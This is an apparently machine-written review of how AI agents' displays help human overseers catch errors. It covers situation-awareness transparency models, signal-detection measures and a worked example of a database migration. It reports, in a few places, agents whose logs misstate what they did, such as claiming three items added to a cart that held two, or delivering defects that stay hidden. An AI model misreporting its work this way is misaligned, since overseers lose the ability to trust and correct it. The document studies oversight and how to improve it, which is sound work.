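# What AI agents should tell their human overseers, and whether forecasts with stated uncertainty help overseers catch errors

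## The overseer's task and how error detection is measured

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, such as filling an online shopping cart, repairing a program or routing a group of vehicles. Many recent agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and are called language-model agents. An agent's overseer is the person who monitors it and approves, corrects or stops what it does. Much of what the overseer knows about the work comes from the agent's display, which may contain a plan, a list of steps taken, the reasons for them, a prediction of what will happen next, or an estimate of how likely the result is to be right. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested such displays for years with simulated decision aids, and other researchers have recently begun to test them with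 language-model agents. The practical question is whether a display helps the overseer notice that something has gone wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave twelve employees of a large technology firm an agent called Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser on the user's behalf. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant into the cart. Of the nine attempts that ran to completion, eight ended correctly. In the other, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged three items as added, and the participant believed the log, but the cart held two. Magentic-UI shows the browser in a panel next to the log, where the participant could have checked the cart.

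The participant could have accepted the order, rejected it, corrected it by adding the missing item, or opened the cart to check it. Opening the cart takes time, and because the agent got eight of nine pizza orders right, most checks would find no error. Overseers who notice a problem may also fail to correct it. In another task, the agent had to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets, and in six runs it failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent had strayed from the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

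*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight in general as monitoring plus intervention, which can mean correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case or escalating a decision to someone else. It describes error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. Detection can fail because the error is hard to see, because the overseer lacks the competence to recognise it, or because the available interventions do not work. A better display mostly helps with the first of these, and it cannot show information the agent never found, such as the price in the aquarium example.

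The overseer's job also grows with the agent's independence, even though the overseer handed over the task to have less to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what an "approver" has to do: judge each decision point as an expert in the task would, guard against unintended outcomes, follow a multi-step plan, and keep in mind the agent's goals, current state and earlier actions.

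### Why a reliable agent is hard to monitor

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions and disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. The participant who believed the pizza log made an error of commission. The bias tends to strengthen as an aid proves reliable.

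*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why this happens. It discusses process plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left a human operator to monitor the result. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator whose equipment has run acceptably for a long time will not be looking. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

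Her more serious objection was that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, so nobody can verify each decision in real time. The operator can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task" if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

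Watching also erodes the ability to step in, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who only supervises loses practice in the task and loses situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will come next. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act suddenly has had no such preparation. Users of language-model agents may choose to be in this position. In the Magentic-UI study, eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review.

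The argument about process plants seems to apply only partly to software agents. The half-hour limit concerns continuous watching for rare events, not answering approval requests or inspecting finished work. An overseer doing either of those tasks can often stop the agent and take as long as they like, which a plant operator could not. The points about competence and losing track of the situation seem to transfer better, since neither depends on the pace of the process.

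Bainbridge also concluded that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria the person can follow, at a pace they can keep up with, even when another method would be technically more efficient. She also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can control it any longer. Programming agents can also produce work with hidden faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with 36 people in which the agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that did not show. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects.

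### The four outcomes of a decision

To count successes and failures, one can reduce the overseer's options to accepting or rejecting the work. A correction counts as a rejection, because the overseer did not let the work stand, and looking further only postpones the decision. Since the work is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
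| Work or advice is right | Hit | Disuse |
| Work or advice is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse was the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Experiments with advice use the narrower meanings in the table, where misuse is accepting wrong advice and disuse is rejecting right advice.

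Correct rejection is the outcome that matters for catching errors. Counting correct rejections requires knowing which work was wrong, and that can depend on who is judging. One participant in the Magentic-UI study asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had returned five of the six, and judged the list good enough. An experimenter who scores that acceptance as misuse is applying a stricter standard than the user's own.

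### Sensitivity and response bias

A raw count of correct rejections doesn't show how well an overseer detects errors, because someone who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects all the correct work. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals, measures how well a person distinguishes correct work from incorrect work separately from how willing they are to approve work. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI.

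The theory supposes that each piece of work leaves the overseer with an impression of soundness, which may be stronger or weaker. Right work looks sounder on average, but the two groups overlap: some errors look fine and some good work looks odd. The overseer accepts whatever lies above a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression that right work makes and the average impression that wrong work makes. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those two averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, which read as follows when "yes" means accepting the agent's work:

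d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-acceptance rate)]

The hit rate is the share of right actions that the overseer accepts, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong actions they accept. The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.4) is about −0.25. A d′ of zero means that the overseer cannot tell right actions from wrong ones, and higher values mean that they can do so better. The value of c is negative if the overseer leans towards accepting actions and positive if they lean towards rejecting them.

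Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and two overseers review all of them.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions approved (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong actions stopped (of 20) | 12 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| False-acceptance rate | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| d′ | about 1.54 | about 1.65 |
| c | about −0.51 | about −0.82 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 86 |

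Overseer B makes more correct decisions than A and has higher sensitivity, but lets ten errors through where A lets through eight, because B leans more toward approving. If B were strict enough to approve only 72 right actions, as A does, it would stop about 13 errors. B commits two more misuses than A and four fewer disuses, so A is preferable whenever letting an error through does more than twice as much harm as holding up a sound action. That is plausible for an irreversible payment but doubtful for a restaurant recommendation.

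By the same arithmetic, a display can raise accuracy without helping anyone catch errors. An overseer with A's sensitivity but no leaning either way (c = 0) would approve about 62 of the right actions and stop about 16 of the wrong ones, for 78 correct decisions. If fluent explanations made all the agent's work, right or wrong, look somewhat sounder and shifted the leaning to −0.51, the results would be those in the column for A. Correct decisions would rise from 78 to 84, while errors stopped would fall from 16 to 12. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would record an improvement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions, where figures for accuracy and for agreement with the AI can hide a shift in how much evidence people require.

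An overseer who aims only for accuracy will drift towards acceptance when the agent is good. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people taking advice from an AI, finds that leaning towards acceptance improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person. For someone with A's sensitivity and an agent that is right four times in five, a leaning of about −0.90 yields the most correct decisions. Out of 100 decisions, that person would get 85 right, compared with 80 if they approved everything, but would stop only 9 of the agent's 20 errors.

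Readers of any experiment on agent displays need separate results for right advice and wrong advice. A rise in hits means the display helped people accept right advice. Only a rise in correct rejections shows that it helped them reject wrong advice, and if hits fell at the same time, people may simply have become more suspicious of all advice.

Published values need careful reading because the definition of a hit varies between papers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where language models act as the overseer, a hit is the correct rejection of an error, so a negative c means a tendency to reject. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors also drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses its meaning. They add that d′ is free of response bias only if both sets of impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that a simple accept-or-reject task cannot test this assumption.

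Small numbers of trials also cause problems. A participant who sees four wrong recommendations and accepts them all has a false-acceptance rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts before calculating. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and false acceptances, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. With twenty wrong actions, the difference between A and B above could easily be due to chance.

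### Calibration

Some displays include the agent's stated confidence, which is its estimate of how likely its advice or result is to be right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the agent is right.

- If an agent attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 actions and 80 turn out right, it is well calibrated at that level.
- If only 60 turn out right, it is overconfident.

Calibration alone does not help an overseer find errors. The agent in the A and B example is right 80 times in 100, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it displayed "80%" beside every action, but the overseer would learn nothing about which 20 to stop. To help the overseer find those 20, the percentage has to be lower on the wrong actions than on the right ones.

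## What situation awareness models say an agent should disclose

A confidence figure that is lower for wrong actions can show an overseer which actions to check. To judge those actions, the overseer also needs to know what the agent is doing, why it chose that course and what it predicts will happen. The best-known list of what an agent should disclose dates from 2014 and builds on an older theory of situation awareness, which researchers developed for pilots, controllers and other people in charge of fast-changing systems.

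### Endsley's three levels

In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Mica Endsley treated situation awareness as a state of knowledge about a changing environment and distinguished three levels of it.

- Perception (Level 1) means noticing the relevant things and their current condition. An air traffic controller sees two aircraft on the screen and reads off their altitudes and headings.
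- Comprehension (Level 2) means grasping what those things add up to, given one's goals. The controller realises that the aircraft are at the same altitude on crossing paths.
- Projection (Level 3) means anticipating what comes next. The controller foresees that the aircraft will pass too close in about three minutes.

Each level depends on the ones before it, since people can't predict what two aircraft will do if they haven't noticed them. Experience makes the higher levels easier to reach. Someone who knows a system well has a mental model of it, an internal picture of how it behaves, and can predict what it will do almost directly from a few familiar signs. A novice has to hold the separate facts in working memory, which fills up quickly. Expectations also affect what people pay attention to. On this theory, automation contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem partly by hiding information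 that people need.

### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) turns Endsley's levels, which describe what a person knows, into a list of what an agent's display should contain. The paper came from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, and most of its examples are military robots. It defines transparency as how well an interface lets its operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. It also draws on a common way of designing agents around beliefs, desires and intentions, and on John Lee's proposal that operators should see an automated system's purpose, process and performance, with the history of each.

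| SAT level | What the agent discloses | Example: a planner for unmanned vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions and plans | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Each vehicle's fuel and speed, the current goal, the proposed route |
| 2. Reasoning | Its reasons, with the constraints and opportunities it took into account | The nearest vehicle lacks the right equipment, so the plan uses one farther away |
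| 3. Projected outcomes | Predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and uncertainty about the predictions | Time to finish, probability of success |

The report sketches displays for each level. For Level 1, a map might show a proposed route as a dashed line that turns solid once the operator confirms it. For Level 2, the size of a vehicle's icon could show how soon the vehicle would reach the target, and the icon's opacity could show how well the vehicle's equipment suits the mission, so that the operator can quickly see why the agent passed over the closest vehicle. For Level 3, a timeline could show how long each vehicle needs for its part of the plan.

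The levels overlap more than the table shows. For example, one display that Chen and colleagues place at Level 2 shows a vehicle's fuel as blocks and turns some of them red if a new plan would take the fuel below the refuelling line. That is a reason for or against the plan, but it is also a prediction. Their lists for Level 2 and Level 3 both include the agent's past performance.

The SAT levels also don't have to build on one another the way Endsley's do. A person must perceive a situation before projecting what will happen next, but a display can be useful without giving the agent's reasons. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

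Chen and colleagues wanted transparent displays to help people accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones, both at high rates. They did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that reveals an agent to be unreliable should make people trust that agent less.

They also counted an outcome missing from the usual four cells: the agent is wrong, and the operator overrides it but makes the wrong adjustment. If responses were scored only as accept or reject, this would count as a success, and so would noticing the estimated aquarium price without finding the right one. Level 1 information might be enough for someone to stop a bad plan, but replacing it with a good one probably requires some of the information at Levels 2 and 3.

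All this information takes time to read, and Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with it. As a partial solution, they had the agent calculate the projections instead of the operator. This saves effort, but the operator then has to check a prediction they did not make.

### Two-way communication and teamwork

In the 2014 model, information flows from the agent to the person. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, argued that it should flow both ways once an agent can use what a person tells it. They describe an agent that reports having planned around three constraints, x, y and z. The operator may know from an intelligence report that z doesn't matter, but might never realise that the plan is worse than it needs to be if the agent doesn't disclose its constraints. The operator also needs a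 way to tell the agent about z, because otherwise they could only accept or reject the plan.

Their revision, the Dynamic SAT model, connects the three levels in loops. A new plan changes which constraints matter and which outcomes the agent predicts, and when a prediction fails, the agent revisits its reasons and plan. They illustrate this with an autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. It meets an obstruction on the way to the tree, chooses a route to the sign that avoids the obstruction, and ends up in a mud puddle. Its state no longer matches its prediction, so it adopts the new goal of getting out of the mud and works out new reasons and predictions. An overseer who had approved the route to the sign would now have a forecast for a plan the vehicle has dropped, so an agent that frequently replans has to keep updating its disclosures.

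The person can enter these loops at any level by changing the plan, questioning the reasoning or supplying information about the likely outcome. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues wanted displays that let people adjust each item they see. The agent also needs information about the person's intent, constraints and overall objective, and both sides need to make clear which tasks are theirs and which they share. The researchers suggested adding a chat box to one of their simulated planners, but noted that it would require either extensive operator training or an agent that could interpret natural language well. Language-model agents largely remove this obstacle because they can interpret ordinary written requests.

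The case for two-way communication was mostly an argument in 2018, since the studies reviewed had varied what the agent displayed but not what the person could say back. Proponents hoped it would make people less likely to follow bad advice. In a 1997 study of a flight-planning aid by Smith, McCoy and Layton, 36% of the participants who saw a poor recommendation before exploring on their own went on to choose it. Proponents also hoped to avoid showing people too much detail, because someone who can ask for a fact does not need every fact on the screen.

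The idea that an agent should disclose the division of labour came partly from Joseph Lyons, whose *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013) distinguishes two kinds of disclosure. In robot-to-human transparency, a robot conveys its purpose, its current task and progress, the principles behind its decisions, and conditions around it such as weather or terrain. In robot-of-human transparency, it conveys its understanding of the person, including who is responsible for what and whether the person seems overloaded. The 2018 revision of SAT adopts the part about responsibilities.

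Lyons's account of robot-to-human transparency overlaps heavily with SAT Levels 1 and 2. Unlike SAT, it has a separate heading for the environment, but it has none for forecasts. An agent designed from Lyons's account would be more likely than one designed from SAT to reveal that it had misread its surroundings, but less likely to reveal what it expected its plan to lead to.

In the talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley said that people who work alongside AI systems need to be aware of the taskwork (the job itself), the agent (its state and what it can do), and the teamwork (who does what). An overseer can have some of this awareness and lack the rest. The participant who believed the pizza log knew what the agent had reported doing (awareness of the agent) but was wrong about what was in the cart (awareness of the task).

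In the same talk, Endsley distinguished transparency from explainability. Transparency best supports situation awareness when it covers the present and the near future. Explanations mostly cover what the system has already done, and they mainly help people build a mental model of it. On this view, a log of completed steps may help an overseer learn how the agent tends to behave, but it is a poor basis for approving the next step.

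### Three meanings of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" at SAT Level 3 can refer to at least three things, and an overseer would respond to each of them differently.

| Meaning | Example | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input uncertainty: a fact the agent relied on is in doubt | "The condition of the road near the gate is unknown" | Find out the fact |
| Spread around a projected outcome | "The vehicle will arrive in 20 to 35 minutes" | Decide whether the worst case is acceptable |
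| Stated confidence in the advice as a whole | "Plan A is 70% likely to be the better plan" | Decide how thoroughly to check the plan |

Chen and colleagues group three kinds of uncertainty under Level 3 of their vehicle planner: an old weather report that may have made some options outdated, wide margins around a projected path, and the probability that the plan achieves its goals. The weather report is an input, so doubt about it arguably belongs with the agent's reasoning at Level 2.

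*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) says that including uncertainty at Level 3 goes beyond Endsley's theory. Its examples involve different kinds of uncertainty. One air traffic display draws red circles to show uncertainty about an aircraft's position, which is an input. A navigation app gives a single arrival time without showing the error that comes from its assumptions about road conditions and speed limits. Another display suggests whether an object is friendly or hostile and shows how likely the suggestion is to be right.

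The researchers acknowledge that an early experiment with a robot presented projections and uncertainty together, which may have obscured differences between the two. Later experiments tested uncertainty in a separate condition, but the uncertainty display for the vehicle planner still combined several disclosures. Vehicles with doubtful capabilities or arrival times looked faded on the map, hollow circles marked uncertain ratings of a plan, and a text box stated what the agent did not know and what it had assumed instead. If people reject more bad plans with such a display, we cannot tell from that result which of these disclosures helped.

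Chen and colleagues found the research on how to express uncertainty far from clear. People handle extreme probabilities badly. For example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, although the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. Their report suggests ranges or graphics instead of bare numbers. Cha and colleagues add that even with moderate probabilities, people decided no better, and sometimes worse, with numbers than with words such as "likely".

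For military use, Chen and colleagues recommend stating a plan's chance of success rather than its chance of failure, because people facing a loss tend to gamble to avoid it. This advice is about choosing between plans. It may misdirect an overseer who is looking for errors, because "95% likely to succeed" draws attention away from the ways the plan could fail.

### An example: moving a customer database

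Suppose the administrator of an online shop tells a language-model agent to move the customer database to the new server tonight and keep the shop open. The agent can read and change both servers and the shop's settings. It inspects them, prepares a plan and asks for approval. The table shows an invented example of what the agent might disclose, and the last column marks the items that the 2014 SAT levels do not name.

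| Item | What the agent discloses | Place in the SAT levels |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | The database occupies 40 gigabytes on the old server. The new server is empty and has enough room. | Level 1 |
| Reading of the request | "Move" means copy the data, switch the shop to the copy and delete the original. "Keep the shop open" allows a pause in orders of up to ten minutes. | Not named (Level 1 names only the goal) |
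| Plan | Copy the data while the shop runs. At 2 a.m. pause orders, copy the latest changes and switch the shop over. Compare the number of records, then delete the original. | Level 1 |
| Reasons and constraints | Few customers order at 2 a.m. The new server runs a newer version of the database software, so the agent has to convert one setting. | Level 2 |
| Assumptions | Last night's backup works. The agent found the file but has not tried to restore it. | Not named |
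| Missing information | A program sends invoices every morning. The agent could not find its settings and does not know whether it connects to the old server. | Not named |
| Projected outcome | The first copy will take 50 to 80 minutes, and the pause in orders 4 to 9 minutes. | Level 3 |
| Irreversible effects | Deleting the original is final unless the backup works. After the switch, new orders exist only on the new server, so going back would mean losing them or merging two databases. | Not named |
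| Forecast | There is a 67% chance that everything, including the invoices, works tomorrow morning. | Level 3 |
| Division of work | The agent will ask again before deleting anything. The administrator has to warn the accountants. | Not named (added in 2018) |

The 67% combines two estimates. The agent estimates a 30% chance that the invoice program still connects to the old server, in which case the invoices will fail, and a 95% chance that everything else works. If the two are independent, the chance that nothing breaks is 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%.

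The administrator may be able to look up the invoice program's settings in a minute. If the program does not use the old server, the forecast rises to 95%. If it does, the plan as written will break the program, and the administrator can tell the agent to change the address before the switch. If the display had shown only the 67% forecast, the administrator would have had a reason to hesitate but nothing specific to check. The wide range in copying time hardly matters, because the shop stays open while the agent makes the first copy.

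None of these numbers would help if the agent had misread the request. An administrator who wanted to keep the original as a fallback could clear up the question about invoices and then see a 95% chance of success for a task they hadn't requested. The forecast is based on the agent's reading of the task, so it cannot reveal that the reading is wrong. The administrator could notice the error from the line that spells out what "move" means, provided the agent reports its interpretation accurately.

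Chen and colleagues come close to asking for this in one of their examples, a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. At Level 1 the robot assesses how well it has understood the operator's instructions, and at Level 2 it reports what information it lacks, such as where it could shelter from enemy fire. The vehicle planner that Cha and colleagues describe disclosed some of its assumptions. These items appear in particular displays but not in the definitions of the levels, so a designer who worked from the definitions alone could leave them out and still claim to have covered all three levels.

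Even the examples don't explicitly mention irreversible effects. A designer could put a warning about deletion under "risk", which Chen and colleagues list at Level 2, or under "predicted consequences" at Level 3, but the model doesn't call for separating it from milder warnings. That difference should affect what an overseer checks when time is short. The agent can redo a failed copy, but if it deletes the original and both the new copy and the backup turn out to be faulty, the shop has lost its customer records. An administrator with ten minutes should therefore test the backup, however confident the agent is about the rest of the plan.

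### Newer frameworks and the EU's requirement

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) covers when and how an agent should disclose information, as well as what it should disclose. It classifies every message by its level of transparency, again from one to three, by the scale of the task it refers to (an immediate action, a short sequence of steps or an overall aim), and by the sense it addresses (sight, hearing or touch). A delivery drone that beeps as it descends uses sound to communicate its current state in an immediate action. A car that projects two routes to the airport onto the road, with times and costs, uses sight to communicate a prediction about an overall aim.

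Li and colleagues use the same level numbers as SAT but define the levels differently. They put goals at Level 2 and planned actions at Level 3, while SAT puts both at Level 1. A designer who had to provide "Level 1" for the database agent would display the plan under SAT, but only the state of the servers under the 2025 scheme. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to look at what the display contained rather than at the level number.

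They advise sending Level 1 messages in real time and holding Level 3 messages until the person has a quiet moment. This makes sense for a driver in traffic, but it would be dangerous for the database agent if the quiet moment came after the deletion. They also recommend giving reasons and predictions during the planning phase, which is better suited to approving a plan.

Li and colleagues give more doubtful advice when they suggest presenting uncertainty as support for a decision, not as a sign that the system is unreliable, so that operators keep their confidence. Sometimes the system is unreliable, and operators should lose some confidence. Li and colleagues illustrate their scheme with scenarios but do not measure whether it helps people catch more errors.

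Gaube and colleagues start from the overseer's side, treating monitoring as a search for cues, or evidence that something may be wrong. The overseer gathers cues until there are enough to justify stepping in. This works only if the cues are available in time and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly.

Suppose that after the copy the old server holds 212,000 customer records and the new one holds 211,400. This cue is available to the administrator only if the display shows both counts before the agent deletes the original. The administrator might overlook the difference among dozens of other figures, or notice it but explain it away, for instance by assuming the agent removed some old test accounts.

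Cues can also come from sources other than the agent. Gaube and colleagues include discrepancies between a system's output and an independent benchmark as cues. The database software can count its own records regardless of what the agent reports, and the browser panel in the pizza order was another independent source. The SAT levels do not cover such evidence because they concern what the agent discloses about itself.

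Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' relevant capacities and limitations, monitor their operation for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article does not explicitly require plans, reasons or forecasts, but an overseer could hardly recognise unexpected behaviour without some idea of what the system was supposed to do.

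The duty does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An agent that moves a shop's customer records would normally fall outside the high-risk category, which covers uses such as hiring.

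### Is situation awareness a cause or a label?

All of these proposals assume that an overseer who understands more will catch more errors. Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. John Flach, in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), warned of circular reasoning, in which investigators conclude that an operator lost situation awareness because the operator responded wrongly, and then use that loss to explain the wrong response. Dekker and Hollnagel, in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), argued that the concept is an everyday notion so general that no observation could refute it. On this view, saying that the participant with the pizza order lacked situation awareness only restates that the participant missed the error.

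Endsley replies that situation awareness is separate from performance and that researchers can measure it separately. In her method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the displays and asks the person questions with known answers, such as where an aircraft is and what it will do next. The scores may not match how well the person then performs, because people can understand a situation fully and decide badly, or misunderstand it and be lucky. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concept on similar grounds in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), since predictions of performance based on a measure of it can be tested and may turn out to be wrong.

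Measuring situation awareness separately from performance answers the charge of circularity, but how well the measures predict it is less settled. Endsley reported in a 2019 review that direct measures of situation awareness generally predict performance. Bakdash and colleagues, in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), objected that the review had counted only positive and statistically significant correlations for this question. That selection guaranteed a favourable answer, and the average correlation was weaker when they included the remaining results.

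Even a strong correlation would not show that awareness helps people catch errors, because attentive or skilled people might both answer the awareness questions well and catch more errors. A better test would change the display and measure whether awareness scores and correct rejections rise together. If awareness scores rose but people still missed the same errors, improving situation awareness would be a poor guide to designing for oversight.

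Another objection is that, even if situation awareness is a sound concept, displaying information to people may not produce it. Li and colleagues say that transparency does not guarantee situation awareness, which also depends on timing, attention and the demands of the task. Gaube and colleagues likewise say that explanations may produce neither real understanding nor reliable intervention.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review some results that support this. In an experiment with the simulated squad robot, adding projections to the display improved people's understanding of the robot's reasons (Level 2 awareness), but also showing uncertainty brought no further benefit. In an experiment with a simulated convoy, showing a short reason for each route change reduced complacency, but adding the age of the information made people about as complacent as they were with no reason. Evidently, the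 items on a display do not correspond one to one with the overseer's levels of awareness.

An overseer may also know things the agent does not. An administrator who installed the invoice program years ago may remember that it uses the old server, which the agent could not find out. That administrator needs little from the display, perhaps only the line saying that the agent could not find the settings.

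## Experiments that add reasons, projections and uncertainty step by step

Researchers usually test a transparent display by adding information in layers. One version shows only what an aid proposes, the next adds its reasons, and later ones add projections or uncertainty. If people reject more wrong advice after a layer is added, that layer probably helped them. An American and an Australian research group have run many of these experiments with versions of the same task, but their results on wrong advice differ.

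### The vehicle-management task

The participant plays the operator of a small fleet of uncrewed vehicles. In the version from IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project, the fleet defends a base with two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. A simulated commander sends a mission, such as dealing with an unknown craft near the shore. The aid recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as a backup. The plans differ in vehicles, routes and sensors, and the participant picks one.

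Picking Plan A when it is right counts as a hit, and picking Plan B when Plan A is wrong counts as a correct rejection. Plan B is always right when Plan A is wrong. This makes scoring simple, but it also makes the task easier than an operator's job often is, because participants never have to work out a better plan themselves.

Participants can catch the aid's errors because they also get information from other sources. In the IMPACT experiments, the aid errs when it lacks an outside fact, such as a change in what the commander wants. Before each mission, the participant receives four messages containing patrol reports, vehicle updates or word from the commander. Two of them bear on the decision, and a participant who remembers the right one can catch the error.

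Psychologists at the University of Western Australia use a version that involves more arithmetic. Each mission offers two vehicles, each described by three figures: travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. The weight given to each figure varies by mission. Symbols on a map mark conditions such as thunderstorms, and a number beside each symbol gives the condition's effect on any vehicle whose route runs through it. The aid errs by leaving out one of these conditions or getting its effect wrong. Participants can find the mistake by checking the map and redoing the sum within the time limit, which is a minute or less.

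### The IMPACT experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the clearest gain in error detection. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one with each display, and the aid was wrong in three of every eight missions. The simplest display showed only the aid's plan. Another added reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed what the aid was unsure of, by making some wedges and vehicle icons see-through and adding lines to the text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

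*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed these results for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and gave separate figures for right and wrong advice. The plan-only row below comes from subtracting the increases given in that review. The d′ and c values are approximate because they are calculated from average rates.

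| Display | Hits | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.10 | −0.17 |

Reasons helped with both kinds of advice. Statements of uncertainty raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points but hardly changed hits, and the change in hits was not statistically significant. Participants got better at telling right plans from wrong ones, and their bias towards accepting them shrank.

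The improvement is smaller in absolute terms than it looks from the percentages, because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per block. On average, participants caught about 2.0 of the three with reasons alone and 2.4 with the uncertainty added. The aid was also wrong 37.5% of the time, which gave them a constant reason to check it, more than an overseer would have with an agent that fails once in fifty tasks.

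Response times and workload did not rise with the fuller displays. Participants trusted the aid's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, and they also rejected more of its bad plans.

It is less clear which kind of disclosure produced the gain. The IMPACT researchers labelled the fullest display SAT Level 3, but as Bhaskara describes it, the added items were all statements of uncertainty rather than projected outcomes. The line about fog names a condition whose effect the aid could not determine, which is closer to input uncertainty than to a forecast of when a vehicle will arrive. The experiment is therefore good evidence for telling overseers about an agent's uncertainty but weak evidence for showing them its predictions.

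A follow-up experiment, described in *Insights into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017), added projections and uncertainty separately. The most basic display showed the plan and the reasons for it. The next added projections, with a chart of each plan's predicted success on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and a sentence such as "Panther will move quickly on the base road" (Panther was one of the vehicles). The fullest display also gave the aid's uncertainties and assumptions. In one mission, the aid could not predict how long a search would take and assumed "that the man will be found quickly".

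The aid was again wrong three times in eight. The rates of hits and correct rejections were both highest when the display included uncertainty. Both were significantly higher with the fullest display than with reasons alone, but the fullest display added both projections and uncertainty. Bhaskara points out that the original report gave no statistics for the change in hits at each step, so it remains unclear how much projections contributed. The IMPACT researchers left the value of adding uncertainty to further research.

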